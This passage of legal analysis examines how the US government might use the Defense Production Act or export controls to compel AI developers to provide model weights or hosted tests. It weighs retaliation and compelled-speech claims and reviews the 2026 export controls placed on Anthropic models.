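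Six months after the tariff ruling, Judge Wilson took a broad view of the Act despite the doctrine. One district court decision about a pipeline is limited evidence, but a developer should not assume that the tariff ruling has made judges hostile to every emergency economic power.

If the Act does not authorize an order, the president cannot simply rely on his general executive power. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court held that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress.

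A compelled-speech claim under the First Amendment would help a developer less than a claim that the order exceeds the Act. Lawyers disagree about whether training a model and shaping its answers is expression. Even if it is, an order for an unchanged copy or for hosted tests of an existing model does not make the developer alter those answers. The claim becomes serious only if the government orders retraining, and even then its strength is uncertain under *Moody v. NetChoice*.

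A retaliation claim could be more useful. In the California case over Anthropic's designation, Judge Lin found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism. If officials ordered weights from a developer soon after it criticized them, and asked nothing of its competitors, the developer could argue that the order was retaliation even if the Act otherwise allowed it. The developer would need evidence of motive, but after that case officials would presumably be more careful about what they said in public.

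### When threats work

The aircraft suppliers in *Eastern Air Lines* are better evidence that threats work than anything in the Anthropic dispute. Pratt & Whitney, which made all of Douglas's engines, sped up military production to protect the priority rating on its commercial orders. The president of Menasco, which made landing gear, testified that serving Douglas first was in the company's economic interest. Menasco still put military orders first because he believed the Act required it.

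Congress had expected the government to use the Act's powers as a threat. In 1950 the Secretary of Commerce told a Senate committee that the government would try voluntary methods first and use its mandatory powers as a "big stick" to encourage cooperation.

The threat worked in the 1960s partly because the government could easily have carried it out. Ordering a factory to build military engines before civilian ones is a core use of the priority power. The suppliers also wanted to keep the benefits of their rating, and the demand didn't require them to give up control of a product.

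A threat to compel hosted tests of a model already on sale would have similar force, since the developer would probably lose in court and might agree to the tests just to negotiate their timing. An unsupported threat to take weights is easier to resist, because the developer has more to lose by giving in and the government might not want a court to rule on how far Section 101 reaches. Anthropic's refusal in February 2026 fits this pattern, though that dispute was about conditions of use.

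On June 12 the Commerce Department used a different power, imposing export controls on Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said it would disable them for all customers (DiMolfetta 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). The models returned on July 1 (Conner).

Export controls restrict what a company may send abroad or provide to foreigners, but they don't ordinarily prohibit sales to Americans. Anthropic may have disabled the models for everyone because it could not reliably tell which users it was still allowed to serve, though other explanations are possible.

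The penalties are also far heavier than those in the Act. A criminal violation of the export rules can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Penalties*. Without a criminal case, the bureau can impose a penalty of $374,474 per violation, as of January 2025, or twice the transaction's value if that is greater. It can also bar a company from exporting.

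The June episode shows that the government can put a developer under intense pressure without using Section 101. Commerce had imposed the controls, so the episode is not an example of a threat succeeding on its own. Unlike a rated order, which requires a company to supply something, the controls stop it from doing so, and they did not themselves give the government a copy of either model.

Officials could offer to lift export controls once a developer agreed to tests. A developer losing revenue every day would probably accept a few weeks of hosted testing. It would have more reason to resist a demand for its weights, because it could resume sales after a suspension but could not be sure of getting back every copy of the weights.
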